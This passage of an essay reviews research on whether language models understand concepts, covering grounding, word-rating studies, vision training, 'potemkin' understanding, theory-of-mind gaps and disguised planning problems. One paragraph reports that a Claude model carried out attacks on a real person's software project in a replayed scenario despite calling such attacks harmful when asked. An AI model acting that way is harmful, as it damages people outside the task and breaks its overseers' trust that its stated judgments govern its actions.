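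A few such connections may be enough to fix the rest. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the numerical codes computers use for them. The model then did well at giving codes for other colour names. In small maps made of text characters, it learned some directions from examples and worked out others, even when the experimenters rotated the map. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how colours relate to other colours and directions to other directions, and it used the examples to match them to the codes and maps. It still saw no colours, since the codes are only numbers.

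A few concepts may consist only of their role in language and reasoning. The meaning of "and" or "or" lies entirely in how the word affects the truth of sentences and the inferences we can draw from them, and neither word refers to an object that a model could observe.

### Borrowed reference

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) holds that people refer to Paris through a profile of descriptions, memories, feelings, inferences, and habits of use and correction. Rhee thinks it is misleading to picture reference as a hook that joins one word to one thing. A language model has no memories of Paris, but people's dealings with the city leave traces in their writing, and training turns these traces into stable numerical relations. Those relations allow a model to distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee calls any reference a model has derivative, because it depends on human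 practice, and language-mediated, because it reaches the model only through words.

This resembles Putnam's reliance on botanists, except that the model relies on other people for every word. Rhee also notes that nobody can inspect the link between another person's thought and Paris. We judge whether people are talking about the city by how they use the name, distinguish cases, accept corrections and return to the topic later. A tester can check all of these in text. Good results would be evidence that a model has a profile for Paris, but not that it could recognise the city from a photograph.

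### Comparing models' ratings with people's

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words for qualities such as how pleasant they are or how strongly people experience them through smell. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares these ratings with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for about 4,400 words. Seven of the scales, such as pleasantness and size, don't explicitly refer to the senses or movement. Another six cover the senses, and five cover actions with different parts of the body.

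The researchers measured how well each model agreed with individual people, and how well those people agreed with one another. A model passed on a scale if there was no evidence that it agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. The models passed in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on the action scales. GPT-4 achieved all six of the sensory and action passes, and it also passed on all seven non-sensorimotor scales.

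Agreeing with one person as well as another person does is a fairly low standard, because individuals differ and a system that predicts the average opinion can beat most of them. The models usually failed it for the senses and actions, which is striking. However, these are old models, and the wording of the task matters. When the researchers asked how strongly the models experienced a word, the models replied that they had no bodies. The researchers then asked what people experience, which a system could in principle learn by reading.

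GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, had a larger advantage over GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on scales that people's ratings link closely to sight. The strength of this link accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across scales, and 26 per cent in Gemini's. But the models also differed in other ways that their makers had not disclosed. DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so training on images may not fully explain the advantage.

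Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, showed that further training on text can bring a model's ratings of how words relate to the senses and actions much closer to people's. They started with GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings for sight had almost no relation to people's (a correlation of −0.08) even though it can take images as input. They trained it on people's ratings of 2,358 words, then tested it on 1,572 others. Agreement between the model and people on which words have similar ratings across all the senses and actions rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. Training on Dutch ratings also helped with English words, but training on multiple-choice questions about the senses hardly helped the model rate words.

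Wu and colleagues see this as a way to narrow the gap between models and embodied people. It also shows that a rating test can't establish whether a model has had contact with the world, because the model's answers about smell became more humanlike after it learned from a table of numbers, without smelling anything.

Current models do well when asked to rate nouns directly, but much worse when asked to list what comes to mind. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated nouns on 14 scales, the best model's correlation with people was within about 0.1 of the correlation between groups of people. When they listed whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, the best correlation was only 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 for people. The models gave too many word associations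 and too few emotions and inner states. Larger models did not do reliably better, and neither image training nor changes to the prompt closed the gap.

A score of 0.97 is a demanding standard because it comes from comparing one large group of people with another, and a single person would probably fall short of it too. An unusual list also isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who hears "justice" and thinks of courts and laws, but not of anger at being cheated, may understand justice perfectly well. The study measures how closely models resemble people, and it gives testers a reason to check whether models overlook feelings that matter to an answer.

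### Adding vision to a language model

Comparing models that differ mainly in whether they were trained on images is a better way to find out what vision contributes. Developers often build a vision-language model by training an existing language model further on images and text. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such models with the language models they came from.

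Their test, TaxonomiGQA, has 148,020 questions and uses only text. A program wrote descriptions of photographs from records of what they showed, such as a dog on a yellow surfboard. The researchers replaced words in the questions with broader categories, so "Are there any dogs?" might become "Are there any mammals?" Each question came with four others about categories the dog doesn't belong to, such as fruit, and a model scored only if it answered all five correctly.

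The vision-trained model did better in six of the seven pairs, although the test included no pictures. But when the researchers asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The models in each pair also organised categories internally in almost the same way, with correlations of at least 0.95. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on images left the models' knowledge of categories mostly unchanged but helped them use it. A test of category membership alone would have missed most of the difference.

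The advantage may be related to appearance. In the pair the researchers examined most closely, the vision-trained model did better on categories whose members look alike, such as equines, than on visually varied ones, such as vertebrates. The evidence for this effect was much weaker in the text-only model. But training on images also exposed the models to more text, which could explain some of the improvement.

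*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Small language models usually start training with random vectors for words. The researcher instead took the starting vectors for some words from a vision system's response to pictures of the things they name, then trained the model only on text, using at most ten million words. In every version of the experiment, this model did better on a test of objects' properties than a matched model that had only text. That test was an exception among the benchmarks, so the benefit seems real but narrow.

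Other work suggests that models do not easily apply what they learn from pictures to language. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that vision-language models fail to use their visual representations for text, though a further training method can help. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) looked for analogies, such as the step from "car" to "cars", in the representations of text models and vision models. Text models put the right answer among their top ten more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with less than 45 per cent for vision models. The analogies came from a text dataset, which probably favoured the text models. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that a model that relates two words correctly will also relate pictures of those things correctly, or the reverse.

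### Which concepts need a test with perception or action?

In TaxonomiGQA, the descriptions already said that there was a dog, so the models never had to recognise one. In every text test, someone or something else has done the perceiving. This is harmless if all the facts that decide whether a concept applies can be put into words or numbers. A tester can investigate "or", "prime number", "checkmate" and "second cousin" to any depth through relations alone. "Second cousin" depends on "parent", but the tester can state who everyone's parents are.

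Many abstract concepts also belong here. Whether a trial was unjust or a promise was broken depends on events a tester can describe. Given what Chlapanis and colleagues found, the cases should include some that depend on what people feel, such as whether a remark was humiliating.

Having concepts such as "purple", "sour" and "elm" in the ordinary sense includes being able to apply them to things nobody has labelled. A model that has only read about elms may know which diseases kill them, just as a learner blind from birth may know how purple relates to other colours. But to find out whether a model can identify an elm, the tester has to show it photographs of unfamiliar trees, preferably including beeches in similar surroundings so that the background doesn't reveal the answer. Testing whether it can identify a sour taste would require a chemical sensor.

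Concepts of skilled movement, such as gripping something gently, need to be tested with a robot or a realistic simulation. A model may write instructions for picking up an egg that are good enough for a person to follow, but the person will adjust their grip when the egg begins to slip. The instructions therefore don't show whether the model could make that adjustment itself.

Most everyday concepts involve both reasoning about things and recognizing them, so the choice of test depends on what people will rely on the system to do. If a doctor writes that a patient's wrist is broken and asks a model which treatments to avoid, a text-only test can cover the task. But if the doctor wants the model to find the fracture, the test has to include X-rays.

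## Does a correct definition show that a model can use the concept?

When words alone are enough to test a concept, the quickest test is to ask for its definition. Mancoridis and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme but could not write in it, worked out what must be true for such a test to be valid. They then measured how often models misuse a concept they have defined correctly.

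### When a short exam is enough

Their framework starts with the set X of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of "haiku" and poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each piece of text a 1 if it counts as a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. People hold only some of the possible interpretations, and these form the set F<sub>h</sub>. Every member of F<sub>h</sub> other than f\* is a way a person might misunderstand the concept.

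Nobody can check a person's interpretation against every piece of text in X. An examiner instead looks for a keystone set, which is a smallest possible set of questions S such that

if f is in F<sub>h</sub> and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, no person with a mistaken interpretation gets all the questions in S right.

Suppose, for simplicity, that people interpret "haiku" in only three ways. Some have it right, some expect lines of five, eight and five syllables, and some accept any poem of three lines. The table shows how each group and an imaginary language model would judge three poems.

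| Interpretation | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem | A 5-7-5 poem in capital letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f\*) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who accepts any three lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Imaginary model | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because both of the mistaken people accept it. An examiner can tell which people understand haikus by asking about that poem alone. The model correctly rejects the poem, so it passes, but it then rejects a valid haiku because it is typed in capitals. No person in this example makes that mistake, so the examiner had no reason to test for it.

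A model has potemkin understanding if it matches f\* on every question in a keystone set but its interpretation differs from f\*. Each case it gets wrong is a potemkin. The name comes from the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

A keystone exam is valid for language models if every interpretation they can have (the set F<sub>l</sub>) is also in F<sub>h</sub>. Otherwise, the examiner needs a new exam based on the mistakes that models make. Adding the haiku in capitals would catch the imaginary model, but another model might make a different mistake. *MalruleLib* (2026) turns students' common mistakes in mathematics into rules that a program can carry out. Until someone has a similar catalogue for language models, a tester has to try out many of the uses that matter instead of inferring from a few questions that the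 model can handle them.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this is too generous to people. Students memorise definitions and standard types of problem, and some pass exams without understanding much. If so, a definition is not a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone set may need several questions. For example, they note that we might not believe a student understands the quadratic formula until we have seen them apply it a few times. Their framework defines a keystone set but gives no way to prove that a particular question belongs in one. In their main experiment, they assumed that a correct definition was enough.

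### From defining a concept to using it

The experiment covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define each concept, and marked the definitions themselves. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model then had to use the concepts in three ways.

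- **Classify.** The model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generate.** The model wrote an example that met extra conditions. It might have to produce an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
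- **Edit.** The model changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. For each concept that a model defined correctly, the researchers calculated a potemkin rate from the model's mistakes in using that concept. The overall rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing.

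These rates are not all on the same scale. A model that guesses will get about half of the yes-or-no classifications right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task to give guessing a score of 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5 per cent of the classifications were wrong. They did not double the other two rates, so 0.40 means that 40 per cent of the attempts failed. The LessWrong post complains that doubling makes the results harder to read, which is fair, but it then halves all three rates and so understates the failures in generation and editing. (One version of the paper also prints 0.44 as the overall classification rate, although the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

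Averaging the models' results separately for each subject, and undoing the doubling, shows how much the failures varied.

| Average share of wrong answers | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models did worst at generating examples in game theory. Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed with every concept they had defined correctly. But the extra conditions were sometimes demanding. For Pareto optimality, a model had to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs, using no number twice, so that a stated number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Someone who understands the concept could easily slip up on a first attempt, so some of these failures may come from losing track of the numbers.

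The models were good at writing examples of the psychological biases but got about a third of the classifications wrong. The answer key for those classifications is open to question. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of each Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the majority view counted as correct, so a model that agreed with an outvoted psychologist was marked wrong. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether, for example, a worried boyfriend is showing "naive cynicism".

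These two problems affect literary techniques less, because a reader can usually check whether a poem is a haiku by counting syllables. The models still got 27 per cent of the classifications wrong and failed 40 per cent of the writing tasks. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so the figures for individual models are rough. But the combined results are hard to explain by unlucky samples or bad marking alone.

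The researchers also tested whether a longer exam would have been more reliable. They simulated exams that required some correct classifications as well as the definition, then checked whether models that passed could answer ten more classification questions without a mistake. Lengthening the exam helped only modestly. But ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would meet it only about 35 per cent of the time.

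### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. They published examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make, and some of these examples are convincing. But examples chosen for being strange can't show how people would do on the tasks overall. Many people who had just learned to define "synesis" (agreement in meaning instead of grammar) would probably misclassify some sentences, and some might well fail to build a game with a specified equilibrium.

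The missing comparison matters because the argument is about a difference between models and people. Potemkins are supposed to be combinations of right and wrong answers that no person would give. To test that, researchers would need to give the same classification, generation and editing tasks to people who can define each concept, then compare how often they fail and which cases they get wrong. The models' 40 per cent failure rate on the writing tasks would look serious if people failed 10 per cent of them, but if people failed 35 per cent, the difficulty of the tasks would explain most of it. Even the critic on LessWrong guesses that people would fail much less often than the models.

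A human comparison would not change how much users should trust these models, though. A model that defines a literary technique correctly but fails to produce it 40 per cent of the time is unreliable at that task, even if people fail just as often.

### Asking a model to check its own examples

A model could fail these tasks because it consistently follows a slightly wrong rule, like the person who expects 5-8-5, or because it follows different rules on different occasions. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own example and asked whether it was an instance of the concept.

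This self-consistency test needs no answer key, because a model that writes a pair of words as a slant rhyme and later denies that they are one must have been wrong at least once. The average score was 0.22, which is again double the actual rate, so the models contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32 per cent. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself slightly more than half the time, about as often as it would have by guessing.

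OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, contradicted itself in less than 2 per cent of cases. But a model can be consistently wrong, just as someone who thinks a haiku has a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will write a poem that way and later confirm that it is a haiku. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself in about 2 per cent of cases, yet it got nearly a quarter of the classifications wrong and failed just over half of the editing tasks. A self-consistency test can therefore expose a misunderstanding, but a good score doesn't rule one out.

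### Is the automated potemkin rate a lower bound?

Mancoridis and colleagues extended self-checking into an automated procedure that works for almost any subject:

1. Give the model a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and continue only if it answers correctly.
2. Ask it to write five more questions that test the same concept.
3. Ask it to answer each new question, and also to produce a version of that answer containing a subtle error.
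4. In a separate conversation, ask it to grade each answer as correct or incorrect.

The model should accept its original answers and reject the altered ones. Each grade that departs from this pattern counts as a potemkin. The average potemkin rate was 0.62, but the researchers had doubled it as before, so 31 per cent of the grades departed from the pattern.

One example is about second cousins. A Claude model correctly said that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which someone at a family reunion tells you, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered that the two of you would be third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when grading it.

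The answer was right. The brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and their great-grandchildren, the two people at the reunion, are third cousins. The mistake was in the grading, so someone who had only asked the question would have received a correct answer.

The researchers describe the automated rate as a lower bound on how often potemkins occur. If a model rejects one of its own answers, it misunderstood the concept either when it wrote the answer (if the answer is wrong) or when it graded it (if the answer is right, as with the third cousins). The procedure also misses wrong answers that the model accepts, so the true rate should be at least as high as the measured one.

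This works only if every bad grade shows a misunderstanding of the concept, but a model can grade badly for other reasons. The instructions tell it to accept an answer only if it is completely correct, including its reasoning, so it might reject a sound answer because of an arithmetic slip or an unclear sentence. It might also have written an ambiguous question. The procedure also counts a potemkin when a model tries to introduce an error, leaves the answer correct, and then rightly accepts it. The failed alteration may come from following the instruction poorly rather than from misunderstanding the concept.

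Newer models' grading can also depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares three versions of a grading prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra graded 99.6 per cent of answers correctly with the basic version, 94.0 per cent with a short version and 83.5 per cent with a long one. GPT-5.5 never fell below 98 per cent. Terra's understanding of the subject is very unlikely to have changed between prompts, so a wrong grade from a model this sensitive to wording is weak evidence that it misunderstands the concept.

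The figure of 0.62 is therefore not a secure lower bound on misunderstanding. Even if the argument worked, it would apply to the 31 per cent of grades that went wrong, not to twice that figure. The rate is better read as a measure of how often models fail to grade their own work as expected, which could be higher or lower than the rate at which they misunderstand the concepts.

The two self-checking tests also rank some models very differently. On the automated procedure, o3-mini's rate was 0.66, but on the other test it almost never contradicted itself about its own examples. This may be because recognising a short example is easier than finding a subtle flaw in a full written answer. It would be unwise to treat either number as a general measure of understanding.

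### Do newer models still have the problem?

No one appears to have published a repeat of the potemkin experiment on models from 2026. Developers have replaced the models it tested several times since, so quoting its rates for current models would be misleading. The framework doesn't depend on those rates, because even a much better model could make mistakes that an exam designed for humans would miss.

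*PolyReal* (2026), a benchmark of practical work in polymer science, includes a similar failure by somewhat newer models. The models had to rank several surfaces by how strongly they repel water, using photographs of droplets on them. A droplet on a water-repellent surface beads up and meets the surface at a large angle, called the contact angle. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 both ranked the surfaces in exactly the reverse order, while a Gemini model got it right. The researchers concluded from o3's written reasoning that it had only a superficial grasp of contact angle. But this is a single question, and a model that knows the rule could still misread the photographs.

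### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

In a larger study, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found a comparable gap in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel and how this affects what they do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* distinguishes recognising what someone believes (explicit theory of mind) from using that belief to predict or judge their behaviour (applied theory of mind).

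Their clearest results come from SimpleToM, a set of 1,147 very short stories by Yuling Gu and colleagues. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report them? If she paid, was that reasonable? Mary can't see inside the can, so she doesn't know about the mould. She will probably pay, and that would be reasonable.

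The researchers tested three fairly small models. They also tried reminding each model by putting the awareness question and the model's own answer to it before the other questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Behaviour, with reminder | Judgement | Judgement, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4 | 50.7 | 62.0 | 74.0 | 85.4 |
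| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 28.9 | 63.2 | 26.2 | 34.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0 | 69.6 | 74.8 | 3.1 | 17.6 |

Without a reminder, the awareness score exceeds the combined score for behaviour and judgement by 21.0 percentage points for Qwen, 71.9 for Llama and 63.6 for GPT-oss. Some scores are far below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so these models were not just answering at random. GPT-oss answered that Mary could not have known about the mould, but then nearly always classed the actions of characters in her position as unreasonable. We would expect this if it based its judgements on what the reader knows.

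The reminder adds only the model's own earlier answer, yet it raised Llama's score for predicting behaviour from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent. Llama could probably already work out what Mary knew but often didn't use this when it predicted her actions. Gu and colleagues had seen a similar rise in GPT-4o, from 49.5 to 82.8 per cent.

Other kinds of help produced mixed results. Combining the reminder with a little training on an answered question from the same type of story raised Llama's behaviour score to 69.7 per cent. Over both applied questions, it still left gaps of about 18 points for Qwen, 48 for Llama and 52 for GPT-oss. Just showing Llama an answered behaviour question improved its predictions about as much, but its judgement score fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent, and Qwen's fell from 74.0 to 45.4. The models may have learned a pattern of answers from the example without getting better at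 reasoning about beliefs.

On two other benchmarks the gaps ranged from 13.7 points to slightly below zero, so some models did better on the applied questions. No model got at least half of the explicit questions right on either benchmark, and a small gap can mean that a model is equally bad at both tasks. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both scores. They also point out that the models they tested had at most about 20 billion parameters and answered only multiple-choice questions, so the results may not hold for the largest current models.

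The nearly perfect awareness scores may also be misleading. The characters in the SimpleToM stories lack some piece of information, so a model that always answered "not aware" would score extremely well without using anything the story says about Mary.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) uses a test that prevents this. In each story, one character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it, sometimes while the first is watching and sometimes not. The model then completes a sentence about where the first character "thinks" the object is, or where they "go to get" it. Both endings should depend only on whether the first character saw the move.

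Across 17 models, the word "thinks" improved the answers when the character had missed the move and made them worse when the character had seen it. The effect was large in a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, tested before any further training. With "thinks", it was right 94 per cent of the time when the character had missed the move, but only 19 per cent of the time when the character had seen it. With "goes to get", the figures were 54 and 90 per cent. People are right about 83 per cent of the time when the character has a false belief.

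Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that writers often use "thinks" when a belief is, or may be, mistaken. A model could learn from this to respond to "thinks" by naming a place where the object is not. It would then score very well on a test made up only of false beliefs without using what the character saw. So a tester should check that the explicit score reflects knowledge before treating a gap between explicit and applied scores as a failure to use what the model knows.

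### Is the ability missing, or does it not control the answer?

Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding an illusion. Queloz and Beckmann argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) that this goes too far. In the rhyming case, GPT-4o could state the rule and, when asked, say that its word "soft" did not rhyme with "out". They think this knowledge did not have enough control over the words the model produced.

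One view is that a language model's output comes from many mechanisms working in parallel, some more reliable than others. The abilities to explain a task, do it and find mistakes in it usually go together in people, but in a model separate mechanisms may support each of them. For example, a Claude model correctly added 36 and 59 and, when asked how, accurately described the method taught in school of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. Researchers who examined its internal activity found that it had instead combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

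Llama's improvement with a reminder fits this view better than the idea that no sound mechanism lies behind its right answers. It doesn't prove this view, because behaviour alone can't show whether a sound mechanism is missing, inactive, misapplied or overruled. Developers might fix a missing ability and an overruled one differently, but for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, both accounts lead to the same advice. For Queloz and Beckmann, whether understanding shown in one ability carries over to another is an open empirical question. A tester who has asked only for explanations should therefore claim only that the model can explain the concept.

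What a model says about a concept can also differ from what it does as an agent. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a Claude model often called an attack on a real person's software project harmful when asked about it separately, yet carried out such attacks when the institute replayed the scenario. This is weaker evidence that a model doesn't understand a concept than a poem that doesn't rhyme, because people also do things they know are harmful.

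## Which changes to a question should change the answer, and which should not?

An answer based on a concept should change when the conditions for applying the concept change, and otherwise stay the same. In the story about the mouldy Pringles, Mary doesn't know about the mould because she can't see into the can. A system that relies on this fact should give the same answer if Mary becomes Tom and the Pringles become peanuts, but a different one if the can becomes a clear bag with the mould against the front.

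A tester needs both kinds of change, because a system that relies on a shortcut can pass a test that uses only one kind. The table compares the right answers with those of two imaginary systems. One always answers that the shopper is unaware of the mould, and the other answers "aware" whenever the story contains the word "clear".

| Story | Right answer | Always "unaware" | Looks for "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
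| Mary picks up the can of Pringles | Unaware | Unaware | Unaware |
| Tom picks up a can of peanuts | Unaware | Unaware | Unaware |
| Mary picks up a clear bag with the mould at the front | Aware | **Unaware** | Aware |
| Mary carries the can past the shop's clear glass doors | Unaware | Unaware | **Aware** |

Each system gets one story wrong (in bold). The first handles every change that should make no difference but misses the one that should change the answer. The second gets that one right but fails on the glass doors. Its mistake shows that it relies on the telltale word, because the glass doors keep that word but remove the reason it mattered.

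### New names for the same rules

Drew McDermott, who wanted researchers to call their UNDERSTAND loop G0034, also created a planning problem with a disguised vocabulary. Researchers later disguised Blocksworld, a classic problem in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks, holding one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block is on the table with nothing on top of it.

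In the disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "Attack". In the *PlanBench* (2022) prompt, Attack requires "Province object", "Planet object" and "Harmony", then makes these false and "Pain object" true. Province means nothing is on top of the block, Planet means the block is on the table, Harmony means the hand is empty and Pain means the hand is holding the block, but solvers don't need to work this out. Any plan that succeeds in one version succeeds in the other after translation, so a program that used only the rules would do equally well on both.

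*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) disguised problems in two ways, with misleading words like these and with random strings. When the researchers asked for the shortest plan, GPT-3 solved none of 600 problems with misleading words and three with random strings. Models of that period were also unreliable at ordinary planning, so the disguises could not lower their scores much. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did much better. It solved 52.8 per cent of the Mystery Blocksworld problems and 37.3 per cent of a new set with random strings, on which earlier models had scored zero. It still did worse than on ordinary Blocksworld, and the problems were small, with three to five blocks.

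Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set far harder tasks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, then replaced every name with a random string. A separate program checked each plan. As a control, they ran classical planners, which search for a plan using only the formal rules and so are unaffected by renaming.

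| Tasks solved out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Every model in the table did worse without meaningful names, but the loss ranged from all of GPT-4.1's solutions to about 6 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The older finding that language models do far worse when a tester renames everything therefore no longer holds for the strongest models, at least in planning. Newer models have come out since these tests.

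Gemini 3.1 Pro might have seen through the disguise. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, for example identifying the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban although every word was gone. It never recognised the other four. If recognition explained its success, we would expect it to lose more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise. In fact it lost seven in each group. (It also solved four more tasks in one domain, Transport, with random strings than with ordinary names, so small differences may be chance.)

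The model used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Meaningful names seem to reduce the reasoning it needs. Similarly, a person could follow the rules for "Attack" but would probably keep looking back at the list.

Renaming can also be gradual. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed a growing share of the words for conditions in Blocksworld, and the language model's success rate fell from 67.5 per cent with no renaming to 40.0 per cent with all of them renamed. The model produced more actions that were in the wrong form or that the rules did not allow at that point, though it never refused to try. The illegal actions are better evidence that the model has lost track of the conditions, because an action in the wrong form may only show trouble copying a strange name.

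### New rules for the same task

A renaming test covers only changes that should not affect the answer. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested changes that should affect it by altering the rules of familiar tasks. They treat a task as a function f<sub>w</sub> that turns an input x into an output under background conditions w. They keep the task and the input the same and change w.

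In base 10, 75 + 48 is 123. In base 9 the answer is 134, because a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In the right-hand column, 5 and 8 make thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the next column, 7, 4 and 1 make twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. Working this out takes a little care and an understanding of carrying, so someone who has only memorised sums can't do it.

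*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) used this sum to test models as graders. The grader had to choose between an answer that worked in base 9 and one that worked in base 10 while claiming to use base 9. The second answer uses the label "base 9" but doesn't adapt the ordinary procedure to fit it.

A model might fail such a task because it ignored or misread the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a much easier question that depends on the same rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4, the best model they tested, when they told it to think step by step.

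| Task and changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Easy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a Python program does, with lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Placing objects on a map, with the compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
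| Drawing conclusions from premises, with premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

In the chess task, GPT-4 could always say where the knights and bishops started, but it judged the openings little better than chance, which was 50 per cent. This is the same kind of gap as the one between defining a concept and using it. The check also prevents some unfair conclusions. An early Claude model fell from 98.7 to 0.9 per cent in base 9, but it answered only 47.5 per cent of the easy questions correctly, so it may not have understood what base 9 was.

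The models' scores also depended on how common a rule is. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, but GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use. We would expect this if it had partly memorised how to add in each base. But most scores were better than chance, and models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones too, so the results do not show pure memorisation.

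The changed version of a question can be harder in itself. Sums in base 9, for example, have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10. When Wu and colleagues asked for a note of a famous tune in an unusual key, a model could reasonably recall the note in the usual key and then convert it, as musicians often do, which takes two steps instead of one. A gap between the two scores may therefore reflect reliance on familiar cases, a real difference in difficulty, or both.

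These models date from early 2023, so their scores shouldn't be quoted for current ones. Reasoning models would probably do much better at adding two-digit numbers in base 9, because it takes a few lines of working, which they are trained to write. The progress in planning since then also suggests this. To use this design today, a tester needs a rule less familiar than base 9, or a problem that requires applying the new rule many times.

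### Removing the right answer

Suppose an exam question describes a patient and lists several treatments. If the tester replaces the right treatment with "None of the other answers", the patient still needs the same treatment, but that option is now correct. A model that works out what the patient needs should choose the new option, while one that matches symptoms to familiar options may choose the most familiar treatment left.

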